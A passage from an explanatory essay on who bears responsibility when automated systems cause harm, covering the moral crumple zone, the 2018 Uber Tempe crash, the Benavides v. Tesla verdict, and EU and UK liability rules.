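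The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for an automated system's behaviour despite having had little control over it. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) mention two accidents in which, they say, the human was blamed for breaking a safety procedure and nobody was charged. In 1981, Kenji Urada died while repairing an automated hydraulic arm that still had its power on, contrary to written safety rules. In 2022, a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Blaming the child is harder to justify than blaming Urada, who was a worker doing maintenance, because a chess robot that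 is safe only if a child follows the procedure is badly designed.

Philosophers have also worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Walker-Munro and Assaad describe this "responsibility gap", an idea they trace to Andreas Matthias, who argued that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for learning machines they could not sufficiently control. In their hypothetical example, a pilot attacks a convoy because the drones assisting her identify it as a military target, but the vehicles are full of refugees. The pilot gave the order, but she depended on the drones for her information. Involving a person in the decision makes it easier to find someone to blame, but does not ensure that the person could have known better.

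The best reply to these critics is that operators sometimes behave recklessly, and the prospect of blame can deter recklessness. A pilot who flies drunk should not be able to blame the cockpit's design. Blaming the system for every bad act would also be unfair to the many operators who follow the rules under the same pressures.

Blame is most likely to deter violations, because people choose to commit them. It does much less to prevent slips. A trader who fears dismissal may check her entries more carefully, but she cannot decide not to make a typing mistake. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker emphasises that people who expect punishment also become defensive, so organisations learn less from accidents and near misses.

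Deterrence is also a reason to hold companies responsible, as in the disputes over coding agents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Sometimes that will be the operator, who could easily have put her phone away, but often it will be the company, because one design change can prevent thousands of people from making the same mistake.

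### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

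| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
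| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. She was walking steadily across the road, but it kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as something travelling along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They could have expected such crossings, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers.

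Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would slow gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

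The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled that feature while driving the car. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

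The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel. Instead, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Phone records show it was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet she used to communicate with the driving system, but the tablet had not required her input in the 19 minutes before the crash.

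The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 miles an hour, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as Uber allowed its system to brake would stop in about 195 feet. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit Herzberg. The calculation assumes the operator could have seen her from that distance at night.

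Either an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking alone would therefore probably have prevented the collision. As with the drivers and the hedge, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the crash each caused.

Uber had also made inattention more likely and harder to detect. It had stopped putting a second operator in each car, who might have noticed that the first was not watching the road. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. She had never been reprimanded, and the company had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. Nobody recorded an error because nothing happened, which illustrates Hollnagel's point about outcomes.

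Herzberg's own actions contributed too. She crossed outside a crosswalk in front of an approaching car, and tests found a level of methamphetamine in her blood that could have impaired her judgement. The median had signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, but it also had brick paving that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's limited oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board approved the probable cause 3–0. Its chairman,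 Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. A database that recorded only the probable cause would classify the crash as human error and omit most of the investigators' findings.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors, who do have to decide whom to charge, announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

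The criminal case resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone in that the law punished only the person nearest the machine, but the term describes people who had little control, and this operator could have taken over at any time. Streaming a show while supervising a test car was a violation, the kind of act that punishment has the best chance of deterring. So punishing the operator was defensible, but it did nothing about the weaknesses in Uber's system or management.

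Uber made those changes separately. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, returned to two operators, began monitoring their attention in real time, made the system retain an object's path after reclassifying it, and allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Replacing a distracted operator with a more careful one would not have made any of these changes.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

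A civil court can divide responsibility between an operator and a company, as a federal jury in Miami did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025.

In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

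Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and the company said no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs accepted that he had been careless but argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to be careless. They said it had sold a system that drivers could use on roads it was not designed for, had not checked drivers' attention well enough, and had encouraged them to trust the system too much. Federal investigators had criticised Autopilot on similar grounds.

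The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Because punitive damages made up more than 80% of that total, the 33% figure greatly understates how much the verdict would cost Tesla.

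The jury's percentages are a judgement about fault and do not measure causation. The crash would almost certainly not have happened if the driver had kept his eyes on the road, and it might not have happened if the car had refused to run Autopilot there. Another jury could accept the same facts and divide the fault differently.

Tesla challenged the verdict in the trial court and said it would appeal. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but this one shows that a driver's admitted carelessness does not necessarily protect a manufacturer from liability.

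### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to establish, before an accident happens, who must prevent foreseeable errors. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including in instructions, advertising and sales material. A provider therefore cannot safely advertise a broad use and then exclude it in the manual. The provider must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. If people predictably stop watching a system, the provider has to plan for that.

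Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

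This division answers some of Leveson's and Elish's concerns, because a company cannot meet its obligations just by naming a person to supervise. It still leaves room for argument about what was foreseeable, because a provider will say that nobody could have predicted a particular misuse, while almost any misuse will look predictable after an accident.

Many of the systems in the cases above fall outside these duties. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules. A coding agent with access to a company's database is not normally classed as high-risk, even if it can delete large amounts of data. Someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

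The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A separate directive on product liability determines when victims can claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it.

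Proving a defect in a complex AI system can be very difficult without access to its records. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, if a defect and a third person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from that person. On the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the victims $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million. Its total could still have been lower, because European courts rarely award punitive damages and generally award much smaller sums for injuries. If the victim was the careless operator, a court can reduce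 or refuse compensation.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The family whose photographs disappeared from a desktop might have a claim under such rules if they could show a defect. PocketOS lost business data, so it would have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers or on other areas of law.

### Britain's "user-in-charge"

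Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the operator more protection. It applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. If such a vehicle needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge".

While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence if it speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. It can be a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure passengers wear seat belts.

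This protection would not have covered the operator in Tempe, because she was supervising a test vehicle that needed constant monitoring, nor would it cover a driver using Autopilot as driver assistance. The Act addresses confusion between the two kinds of system partly by making it an offence to market a vehicle not authorised as self-driving in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government has been planning to bring the whole system into force in 2027.

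The user-in-charge loses the protection when the vehicle has asked her to take over and the time it allows has run out. The Act requires that time to be long enough for her to take control safely, but officials will have to decide how long that is for someone who may have been reading or watching a film. If they allow too little, she could become legally responsible for the vehicle before she understands what is happening on the road.
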